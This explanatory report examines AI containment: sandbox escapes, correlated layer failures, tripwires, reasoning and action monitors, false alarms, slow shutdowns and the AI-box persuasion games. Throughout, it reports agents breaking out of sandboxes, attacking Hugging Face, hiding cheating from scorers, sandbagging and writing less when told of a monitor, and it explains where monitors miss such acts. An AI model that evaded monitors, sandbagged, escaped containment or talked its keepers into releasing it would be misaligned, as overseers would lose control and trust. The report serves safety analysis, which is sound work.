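Anthropic found that the standard components held and that the parts it built itself failed. This is a reasonable argument for using well-tested software and adding as little to it as possible. But the article covers only flaws that somebody found, and the good record of the standard components comes largely from attacks by people. That record is weaker evidence of how they will hold up against AI models that can search for flaws for hours without a break.

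### Limits that do not depend on motives

The main argument for sandboxes is that they work the same way whatever causes a harmful action. With a sandbox, developers don't have to determine whether a model is following its own plan or a stranger's hidden instructions, which they often can't do.

Safeguards in the model, by contrast, only make bad actions less likely. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a second model approves or refuses commands on the user's behalf. By Anthropic's figures, it stops about 83% of the actions in which Claude goes further than it should. Willison reports an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that got past auto mode about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted outbound network access.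 Australia's cyber security agency also warns, in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), against relying solely on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards.

Sandboxes also limit the damage an agent can do. Suppose an agent works in a virtual machine that holds copies of ten files and has no network connection. As long as the barrier holds, the worst it can do is ruin ten copies, and the developer can delete the virtual machine and start again. But the limit depends on how much access people give the agent. Claude Code can read much of the user's computer, so if the user turns on network access, anything Claude can read might be sent out. Developers also use some of the safety they gain from better containment to give agents more to do. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do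 a year earlier.

### Attack surfaces and shared services

If an agent can break out of its sandbox, safety depends on the agent's motives again. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues reported that critical flaws had been found within the previous two years in every major virtualization and sandboxing product they examined, and they expected that many more remained. At the time, finding such flaws took skilled people a lot of work, which was partly why sandboxes were safe in practice.

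AI models can now do some of the work of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular, which also built the test environments in Anthropic's incidents, tests models on this. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top difficulty category.

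*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI cybersecurity model repeatedly broke out of an ordinary virtual machine but not out of Firecracker, which has fewer features. Schneier (2026) drew attention to the test in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. The test was run on one person's computer, so it doesn't establish a failure rate, and the model might have broken out of Firecracker with more time. But the contrast suggests that developers can make a sandbox considerably more secure by removing features the agent doesn't need. Trail of Bits, a security firm, also recommends software that receives security fixes quickly, because the older, more stable versions many engineers prefer can go without a fix long after it becomes public.

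AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test measured attack rather than escape from a sandbox, but it is relevant to containment, partly because a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). A contained agent also starts on the inside. The network had no active defenders, so the result is hard to apply to a developer that watches its systems closely. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, which might have given a security team time to notice.

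A strong barrier around each sandbox also does little good if something outside connects the sandboxes, as OpenAI's package server did. Developers could give each sandbox its own copy of the packages, but that takes more storage and time. They could instead let agents read from the shared server without writing to it, but that still leaves complicated software within every agent's reach. iximiuz Labs observes that limited network access quickly becomes full internet access.

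Redesigning such connections can delay other work. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident and could not resume most of its evaluation activity until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Layers that fail together

The 2017 guidelines recommend combining different kinds of mechanisms, so that a flaw in one does not compromise the whole container. Simple arithmetic shows why this variety matters more than the number of layers.

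Suppose a container has three layers, each of which fails to stop 1% of serious escape attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose there is also a 0.1% chance of a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that defeats all three layers at once. The chance of an escape becomes

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001,

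or about one in a thousand. Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared fault. A fourth independent layer, also with a 1% failure rate, would leave the total at about one in a thousand, whereas halving the chance of the shared fault would cut the total almost in half.

A single technical flaw can defeat several safeguards at once, as when a kernel flaw opens every container on a machine. Human mistakes can do the same. In Anthropic's incidents, one mistaken belief about the test environment undermined both the sealed network and Claude's own restraint, so it would have been wrong to count them as separate layers. Exposed passwords can also undermine several layers, as when OpenAI's agents reached credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

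The layers' failures are also correlated because they all depend on the same agent's skill. An agent that has beaten one layer is probably more likely than average to beat the next, even if nobody has made a mistake or exposed a password. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first layer fails 1% of the time, the second fails in 30% of those cases, and the third fails in half of the cases where the first two fail. The chance of an escape is then 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15%, which is 1,500 times the chance for three independent layers that each fail 1% of the time. Developers therefore can't simply multiply failure rates that they measured one layer at a time.

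### Many runs

Developers run agents a very large number of times, and a small risk per run adds up. If each run has the same chance *p* of a containment failure and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Anthropic's July 2026 review covered 141,006 runs. If each run had a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 76%. The per-run rate is an illustration, not an estimate of Anthropic's actual risk. The table applies the same formula to the layered containers.

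| Chance of failure per run | Average number of failures in 141,006 runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million (three independent layers) | 0.14 | 13% |
| One in 100,000 | 1.4 | 76% |
| One in 1,000 (three layers with a common cause) | 141 | Almost certain |

To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over the same number of runs, a developer would need a failure rate of about one in 14 million per run. Even three independent layers that each stop 99% of attempts fall well short. The table also treats every run as a serious attempt to escape, but most runs are not, so the real risk depends on how often agents try.

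Anthropic's figures on prompt injection show how repetition helps attackers. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. If the attempts had been independent, each with exactly a 0.1% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in 9.5% of cases.

Real runs are not independent, and this can change the risk in either direction. At OpenAI and AISI, agents left messages that helped later agents, so one success made others more likely. Trail of Bits recommends a clean environment for each use and a limit on how long agents can work, both of which would reduce this effect. A configuration error, by contrast, is present in either every run of a test or none. If the 0.1% common cause in the table were such an error, it would most likely cause no failures, but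 there would be a small chance that all 141,006 runs were exposed to it. Repeating the test would give more agents a chance to find the error, but would not make it more likely to exist. A developer can protect every run by checking for such errors before the first one.

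## What can tripwires and monitoring catch, and how soon?

No developer can find every flaw in a sandbox before the first run. Tripwires and monitoring are meant to reveal an escape attempt in time to stop it. Whether they succeed depends partly on what they can observe and partly on how people respond to alarms.

### Semantic and technical tripwires

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues distinguished semantic tripwires from technical ones. A semantic tripwire depends on the content of a system's thoughts or plans, and might halt a system that starts working out how to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire depends only on how the program runs, and might halt a system that alters its own code for any reason.

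In the programming test described earlier, the alarm on the answer file is a technical tripwire. It goes off when the agent opens the file, even by accident. A semantic tripwire would go off when the agent planned to look for the answers, possibly before it had touched any file, but this would require some way of recognising a plan.

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires in detail, because nobody knew what algorithms an AGI would use or how it would store its plans. They recommended working on technical tripwires, and on ways to hide tripwires from a system that can read its own memory. They also saw a use for fake escape routes that raise an alarm when a system tries them.

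Language models have made semantic tripwires more practical. Many models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and a second model can search that text for suspicious plans. Developers still use technical tripwires. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was adding "deception-based tripwires", which usually means decoys, such as fake credentials that no legitimate task would need.

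An alarm is useful even when the barrier holds, because it can alert developers to a failed attempt so they can shut the system down and undo any partial progress. Without an alarm, the system can try one weakness after another without risking a shutdown, and build on whatever progress it makes.

All this assumes that people respond to the alarms. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms, with disastrous results. A developer who has stopped ten runs because of false alarms has some reason to doubt the eleventh, and a deadline makes it more tempting to switch the tripwire off.

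### Restarting after an alarm

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested monitoring an AGI with tripwires and shutting it down if it appeared to be behaving dangerously. This approach is attractive because developers can use it without having solved alignment or knowing exactly how the system will fail, as long as they can name some things a safe system would not do. They may then be able to stop a dangerous system during development, before it has done much harm.

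Babcock and colleagues pointed out that an AGI might try to bypass or remove its tripwires, because a shutdown would prevent it from pursuing almost any goal. They proposed keeping the tripwires behind barriers inside the container.

Another objection is that developers may adjust the system after each alarm and restart it until the alarms stop. The resulting system may be safe, or it may be dangerous in a way that the tripwires don't cover. A dangerous system can get through this process without knowing that the tripwires exist, because the developers keep changing it until it sets off no alarms.

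A hypothetical example shows when this matters. Of 100 systems, 50 are safe, 40 are dangerous and set off an alarm, and 10 are dangerous but don't set it off. If the developers scrap the 40, the dangerous share falls from 50% to 17%, or 10 of the remaining 60. But suppose they instead adjust the 40 until the alarm stops, which makes 8 safe and leaves 32 dangerous. Then 42 of the 100 systems are dangerous, compared with 50 at the start, and none of the 42 will set off the alarm.

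Training can make a model's reasoning reveal less. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a small language model to pass the visible tests on programming tasks while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They picked a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its reasoning. The monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheating. They were trying to produce evasion, so the result doesn't show how often it happens by accident. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe how this could also happen gradually. If developers keep using a monitor to find and fix the flaws that models exploit in training, then over many training runs they may favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

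The reply to this objection is that it applies to careless restarting, and that a tripwire still provides information if somebody investigates before running the system again. An investigation can show what the system tried and whether other runs tried the same thing. In July, OpenAI's tests resumed after a quick repair of the package server, and agents soon found new routes. By contrast, the investigation that followed the alert of 19 July uncovered the agents' attack on Hugging Face.

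Developers can also abandon the system. After another agent reached the internet in September, OpenAI said it would not resume training that model (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). This wastes the work already done on the model, but it removes the temptation to adjust the model until it stops setting off alarms.

People may not be able to investigate an incident thoroughly without help from AI. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days to review the agents' messages and files, along with 1,300 transcripts, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. They relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe it deceived them but have no way to confirm this. Babcock and colleagues add that alarms might need to leave out some details of what happened, in case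 a system used those details to influence the people responding.

### What monitors can read

A monitor may inspect what an agent does, the network traffic it causes, or the reasoning it writes. Some newer monitors also inspect the numerical activity inside the model. Each source of evidence has its own gaps.

| What the monitor reads | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions: commands, use of tools, results | An attempt to open a forbidden file or disable a safeguard | Harmful steps that resemble ordinary work; deliberately poor work |
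| Network traffic: destinations, amounts, timing | Unusual transfers; contact with a new destination | Misuse of an approved destination; damage inside the sandbox |
| Written reasoning | Plans and motives, sometimes before the agent acts | Anything the model does not write down |
| Internal activity | Signs of trouble in a model that writes little | Patterns that the detector has not learned to recognise |

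Traffic monitoring eventually exposed the AISI agents by detecting unusual data transfers. It would have been much less useful against the Claude Cowork flaw that allowed uploads to a stranger's account, because the files would have gone to Anthropic's servers, like Cowork's normal traffic.

Monitoring actions is useful because an agent must act to do most kinds of harm. It works less well against "sandbagging", when a model deliberately performs below its ability, because the model takes no forbidden action and only makes mistakes, as honest models also do. If a model sandbags during safety tests, developers may give it more freedom than they would if they knew its true ability.

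### Why written reasoning can reveal a plan

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from several leading AI companies, give two reasons why a model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", may be worth monitoring.

The stronger reason is that nearly all leading language models have to write out some of their reasoning when a task takes a long enough series of dependent steps. They use a design called the Transformer, which passes information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text it produces. Information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text the model has already written, so the written reasoning serves as working memory. If the most dangerous tasks require long planning, some of that planning has to appear in text.

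The other reason is that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Models caught cheating were easy to identify because they had written things like "Let's hack". But a habit offers less assurance than a necessity, because training might remove it, or a model might drop it if it learns that someone is reading.

OpenAI found that in July some of its agents tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer. These agents were explicit about this in their reasoning, and none of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors read.

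The argument from necessity establishes only that some reasoning must pass through the text, not that a person could understand it or that it would include the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn against treating harmless-looking reasoning as strong evidence that a model is safe. They also expect several developments to make the reasoning less informative. Developers might train models to reason more briefly or to make their reasoning look good. Heavier training on results alone might let the text drift away from readable English, and new designs might let models do more of their thinking without writing.

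### Measurements since 2025

Later results broadly support the distinction between necessity and propensity. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a finding from MonitorBench, a benchmark in which researchers insert information into a model's task. The model's reasoning revealed less when the inserted information was a hint that mainly affected the final answer than when it was a condition that shaped the intermediate steps. A model doesn't need to reason about a hinted answer to copy it.

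Anwar and colleagues measured what happens when developers shorten reasoning to save money. They trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly, and had another model rate its reasoning for completeness and readability on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of difficult science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then tried to reverse the loss with further training that rewarded the model when its reasoning made its output easier to predict. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward for each answer was

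log P(output | prompt, its own reasoning) − log [average P(output | prompt, each reasoning sampled)].

The second term averages over several pieces of reasoning that the model wrote for the same prompt. The reward is high if the output depends on the particular reasoning that preceded it, and low if the output would have been just as likely after any of the others. The training recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It also raised the monitor's catch rate from 1.4% to 37.4% for the small model that had learned to hide its cheating, though most of the cheating still went undetected.

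The most important measurements concern GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's tests of how well the model solves mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. AISI put Astra's "time horizon" at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. A time horizon is the length of problem a model solves about half the time, conventionally measured by how long the problem takes a person. AISI noted that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. AISI did not test directly whether Astra evades monitors.

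If the result holds, it weakens the argument from necessity, because fewer tasks would require the model to write down its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers what a developer would need to show before basing a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) on this kind of monitoring. One requirement is evidence that the model could not cause a catastrophe using only unwritten reasoning, which becomes harder to show as that reasoning improves.

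OpenAI compared monitors that saw only a model's reasoning with monitors that also saw its actions. In one test, OpenAI instructed the model Astra to attack a decoy. The reasoning-only monitor caught every successful attack when nobody had mentioned monitoring to Astra. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model wrote less and the monitor caught substantially fewer successful attacks. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught all of them.

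Sandbagging was much harder to detect. When OpenAI told the models to answer some questions wrongly and avoid detection, a monitor that saw only their reasoning caught under 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly 100% of Sol's. Letting the monitor see the models' actions as well helped little, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* also quotes the system card's finding that monitoring actions and reasoning together was "significantly" less effective for Astra than for Sol across most output lengths.

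In one OpenAI test, Astra had to solve hard mathematics problems in secret while doing other work. The problems required written reasoning, and the monitor always noticed. OpenAI finds this somewhat reassuring and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, disputes this, arguing that a harmful task might require written reasoning but nothing incriminating. For instance, an agent planning to steal files could write out how the storage system works and never mention why it wants to know. This is a fair objection to monitoring reasoning alone, though the theft itself would still leave a trail of actions.

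Accounts also differ on why monitoring has become harder. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, says the company's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Pachocki attributes this to the mixing of reasoning with communication and tool use, which developers have to supervise, and to models' growing ability to control their reasoning and to think without writing. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes another possible cause, a technique called recurrent depth that leaves part of the model's reasoning outside ordinary language. OpenAI believes this has had little effect so far. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that the decline is too steep for greater ability alone to explain.

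The cause matters because a design choice would be easier to reverse than an effect of greater ability. In September, according to Transformer, Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper and now a safety researcher at OpenAI, described monitorability as a core part of the company's strategy with "no good substitute now".

### False alarms

A monitor can be accurate on each run and still give mostly false alarms, because dangerous runs are rare. Suppose a developer carries out 100,000 runs, of which 10 are dangerous. The monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises

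10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms

and

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

Only 9 of about 1,009 alarms are real, or 0.9%. If staff spent half an hour on each alarm, they would need about 505 hours to find the nine real ones, and the tenth dangerous run would have raised no alarm.

A better catch rate makes little difference to this workload. Even a monitor that caught all ten would raise about 1,010 alarms, of which only 10 would be true. Reducing false alarms helps much more, as the following figures show for a monitor that still catches nine of the ten.

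| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | About 10 | Almost half |

Catching more cheating often means wrongly flagging more honest runs. When Anwar and colleagues retrained their deceptive model without limiting how far its behaviour could change, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest runs. With the limit, it caught 37.4% and wrongly flagged 3.9%. Over 100,000 mostly harmless runs, those rates would produce roughly 20,000 and 3,900 false alarms.

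Developers can reduce the burden by having a slower, more careful monitor check the first one's alarms. If the second monitor confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, people will receive a manageable total of about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones. However, the two stages together will miss about two of the ten dangerous runs. The calculation also assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently, which is optimistic if both are similar models reading the same text.

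The number of false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on how it responds to each alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the developer can easily have the model try again. The same monitor would be intolerable if every alarm woke an engineer or ended a long training run.

Alarms are also more likely to be real once an incident has started. As the attack on Hugging Face grew, most of the OpenAI agents active on the message board took part in it, so an alarm about any of them would probably have been real. Staff used to false alarms should therefore give more weight to several related alarms that arrive together.

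### Repeated chances to detect an agent

A monitor that is poor at catching single actions may still catch an agent that has to take many. Suppose it has a 20% chance of detecting each harmful action, and the agent needs 20 such actions. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all of them is

0.8<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.012,

so the chance of catching at least one is about 99%.

But the misses may have a common cause, such as the agent writing no reasoning or working through a service that the monitor does not cover. Suppose that in half of all dangerous runs the monitor has a 40% chance of detecting each action, and in the other half it has no chance. The average is still 20% per action, but the chance of catching the agent can't exceed 50%, however many actions it takes. At the extreme, the monitor detects either every action in a run or none, and further actions don't raise the chance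 of catching the agent at all.

| Harmful actions | Independent misses | Half of runs invisible | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

A test that reports only the average rate per action can't distinguish these cases. Developers would need to measure how often the monitor misses an entire run. Astra's behaviour when told about monitoring is a reason to expect misses to be related within a run, since a model that writes less because it knows about the monitor will probably do so throughout.

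False alarms add up in the same way. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and each run has 20 actions, about 18% of harmless runs will raise at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. A developer with 100,000 harmless runs would have about 18,000 runs with false alarms.

Detection may also come too late. Even if misses are independent, the first detection would come on average at the fifth harmful action, and there is about a 51% chance that the first three pass unnoticed. That may be acceptable if the early actions are only preparation, but not if the second one publishes somebody's private data.

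### OpenAI's expanded monitoring

Before July, OpenAI monitored the reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not monitor the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a broader monitoring system. OpenAI requires it for evaluations and reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, when the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also requires it whenever Astra uses tools internally, and in September it extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools.

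The system works in stages, which makes sense given the problem of false alarms. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the first detection, even if everyone met the targets.

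OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, though this varies considerably between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company does not plan to pass the cost on to customers and has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors. The overall cost is therefore unknown, but it may be modest compared with that of an incident. OpenAI paused some of its most important training for two weeks in response to the July incident.

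OpenAI says that its current system would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already studied this incident and used what it learned to improve its monitors' ability to recognise that kind of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence about the next incident, which may look different. We also learn little from it about covert sandbagging, which OpenAI doubts it could reliably catch in Astra.

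A timely page also might not have stopped the tests, since OpenAI staff had let them continue after the warnings in May and June.

### From alarm to shut-off

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that safeguards must "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions. It makes sense to treat detection and containment as one task, because the agent keeps working until someone or something stops it. If a monitor has a 90% chance of raising an alarm in time, staff have a 90% chance of acting on it, and the shutdown has a 90% chance of working, all three steps succeed only about 73% of the time.

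Stan reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training sandbox used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

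The wait for an alert therefore accounted for only about 12 of the roughly 160 minutes that the agent had access to the chatbot. Even an instant alert would have shortened the incident by less than a tenth. If this was one of the most serious alerts, OpenAI's August rules called for a pause within half an hour, and the run continued for about two hours past that limit. At AISI in July, by contrast, almost all of the delay came before the alert.

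After the September incident, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It had already been working on more reliable ways to stop such a run. Its August report on Hugging Face describes tools for halting every evaluation of a given type, or every copy of a given agent, across the company. OpenAI is also developing a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Automatic shutdown would remove the delay while somebody decides, but each false alarm would interrupt real work. Pausing a run so that it can resume later would reduce the disruption.

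The automatic stop failed when OpenAI needed it, which suggests testing it on running jobs beforehand. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues recommended independent real-time supervision, with varied drills to check that it works. A useful drill would include stopping a job, because on 20 September OpenAI would have passed a test that ended when somebody acknowledged the alert.

Some political proposals address who should control the switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, whereas a rival bill would leave the decision with companies. Neither bill would have helped in September, because the staff already had the authority to stop the run but the mechanism failed. Two days before the incident, California's governor signed an order that addresses this kind of failure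 more directly, by directing officials to check regularly that a switch works. Stopping a widely used model would be even harder, as Stan notes, because copies run in many data centres and its developer may not control all of them.

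## Could a contained AI persuade people to release it?

Containment measures leave some decisions to people, such as whether an alarm is false or whether a test may contact another website. An AI system could therefore get out by influencing those people, without attacking its sandbox.

### The argument from persuasion

The argument has three premises:

1. A contained system is useful only if somebody reads what it produces.
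2. Some of those readers can loosen its confinement, or can influence people who can.
3. What people read affects what they decide.

It follows that a persuasive enough system could escape a container with no technical flaws. The argument doesn't establish how persuasive the system would have to be. Perhaps no message of reasonable length would persuade a particular person to release it, in which case greater intelligence would not help. Developers can also ensure that few of the people who read the system's output have any control over its confinement.

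Bloom and Multicore list dramatic appeals that a system might make, such as promising enormous wealth to whoever releases it, or predicting a disaster and then claiming that it could have prevented it. In the programming test described earlier, a routine request might be enough. The agent could report that the repair needs a package from a second server, and a busy developer might add that server to the approved list without thinking of this as releasing the agent. Most of the requests that Claude Code's users readily approved were presumably reasonable, but their habit suggests that people who grant permissions all day do not need much persuading.

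### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was arguing with people who wanted to seal an advanced AI in a computer with a single text channel to its programmers. Some of them said they could refuse to let it out no matter what it wrote. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private online chat while one of them played the gatekeeper, and to pay $10 if the gatekeeper didn't let him out.

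Yudkowsky's published rules require the gatekeeper to keep talking for an agreed minimum time, and recommend at least two hours. The gatekeeper may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may step out of character. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately releases the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count, and neither does persuading the gatekeeper to accept a gift that a real AI could use to escape.

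The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, but can offer anything within the story and decide the result of any test of the offer. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and may not consult friends. The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more.

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, with $20 at stake in the second game. Both released the AI. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules after the second game, and says he had followed the AI player's rules in both games.

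Yudkowsky described three more games in a 2008 essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had begun offering stakes of thousands of dollars, more out of curiosity than from a firm belief that an AI could not persuade them. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. The gatekeeper who released him later recalled being indifferent to the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win.

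Other people also played the game. Bloom and Multicore report that Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 trials, with no time limit and with participants Corwin had approached. They say that Corwin and Yudkowsky both won many times but not always, and they do not give a number for Corwin's wins. A player called Tuxedage reported three wins and three losses by the end of 2013, though the running updates do not quite add up to that total.

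| Player as the AI | Games | Terms | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | Stakes of $10 and $20 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky, later | 3 | Higher stakes | 1 |
| Corwin | 26 | No time limit | "Many", with no count given |
| Tuxedage, to the end of 2013 | 6 | Varied | 3, by the player's own total |

Nobody seems to have kept a full record of these games. In *I attempted the AI box experiment again and won* (2013), Tuxedage disputed that people "just keep letting the AI out" and believed that only Yudkowsky and Tuxedage had ever won as the AI. That belief conflicts with the reports of Corwin's wins. Any overall escape rate is therefore a guess.

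Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret because, as he explained in a mailing-list message of July 2002, he did not want people to read a transcript and decide that they would have held out. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether a gatekeeper misunderstood the rules, gave in from boredom or wanted to help make a point about AI risk. Some readers have suspected that the players faked the games. The two losses count against this, since someone faking the results would have had little reason to lose when the stakes were high. A few later players published their conversations, including a full log from 2012.

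### How much the games prove

The usual objection on internet forums is that the games provide far less evidence about real AI systems than people imply. One critic thought other arguments for worrying were stronger and simpler, such as that an AI would have reason to behave well in every test until its developers no longer controlled it. Another complaint in the same discussion was that human gatekeepers are a poor model for real containment, because programmers don't use people as parts of their test equipment.

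Defenders reply that the games test a narrower claim, that no amount of skill could talk a determined person into a release. One success by an ordinary human refutes it, so the reply is correct about that claim. Russell and McFadzean were confident beforehand that they could not be persuaded, and both were wrong. Other people may be right about themselves, but their confidence is weaker evidence of it than it seemed before the games.

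Yudkowsky's five games do not establish how often people would release a contained AI. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the games had been independent trials with the same chance of release each time, three releases would be compatible with a chance anywhere from about 15% to 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The games did not meet those conditions, because the players chose one another and the stakes changed. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, which suited his purpose but did not give him a typical group.

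The game also differs from real containment. Some differences help the AI player, since the gatekeeper has to keep reading, can't ask a colleague and must accept invented test results, and releasing a pretend AI harms nobody. Others make the task much harder than a real system's, because the AI player has only human ability and usually a few hours, and can't win by trickery or by exploiting a careless concession. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game with no money at stake. Its anonymous gatekeeper had reasoned that a fairly clever human could do nothing very surprising in two hours, and that the rules always allowed a stubborn refusal.

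Players disagree about whether money makes the game more realistic. A gatekeeper with a large bet has a reason to refuse even if convinced that release would be right in the story. A real gatekeeper who was convinced that release was right might have no reason left to refuse, so the bet could make the game too hard for the AI player. But real staff also have jobs to protect and legal duties to meet, and a gatekeeper with only $10 at stake has no comparable reason to refuse. Yudkowsky's two losses are consistent with the view that outside stakes matter, but two games are too few to establish it.

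None of the games tested trained staff, a group that had to agree, or people who saw only a restricted kind of answer. Yudkowsky suggested trying committees of gatekeepers in 2002 but did not have time to run such games. The gatekeeper who lost the third game still favours boxing AI systems where it makes sense. That view is consistent with the loss, because the game tests one poorly protected arrangement, in which a single person both talks to the AI and can release it.

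### Making persuasion harder

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined better arrangements for containing oracles, the question-answering systems introduced earlier. They considered limiting what an oracle may answer, using several keepers, and setting rules that prevent any one person from releasing it alone. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

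Limiting an AI's answers leaves it less room to persuade. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries three, whereas a page of English carries a few thousand. A single "yes" seems unlikely to win a keeper's sympathy, but it could still do harm if the question was whether a drug is safe and the answer was false. Operators also have to limit the number of questions, since 20 yes-or-no answers can form more than a million different sequences.

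Under this limit, the oracle can't explain itself or propose anything its users haven't thought of. In the programming test, the developer would have to write out the possible repairs in advance, which is most of the work of making one. A milder limit allows free text but no conversation, so the system can't adjust its case to the reader's objections.

Armstrong later helped to design an oracle that would gain nothing by persuading anyone. Before anybody reads an answer, a random draw decides whether to hide it. The system earns a reward only for hidden answers, based on how closely they match what then happens. A hidden answer can't influence anyone, so the system does best by predicting accurately. If the draw hides one answer in 100, the operators can still use the other 99. The design suits only questions that events later settle. It also depends on training a system that actually pursues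 only this reward, so it relies partly on alignment.

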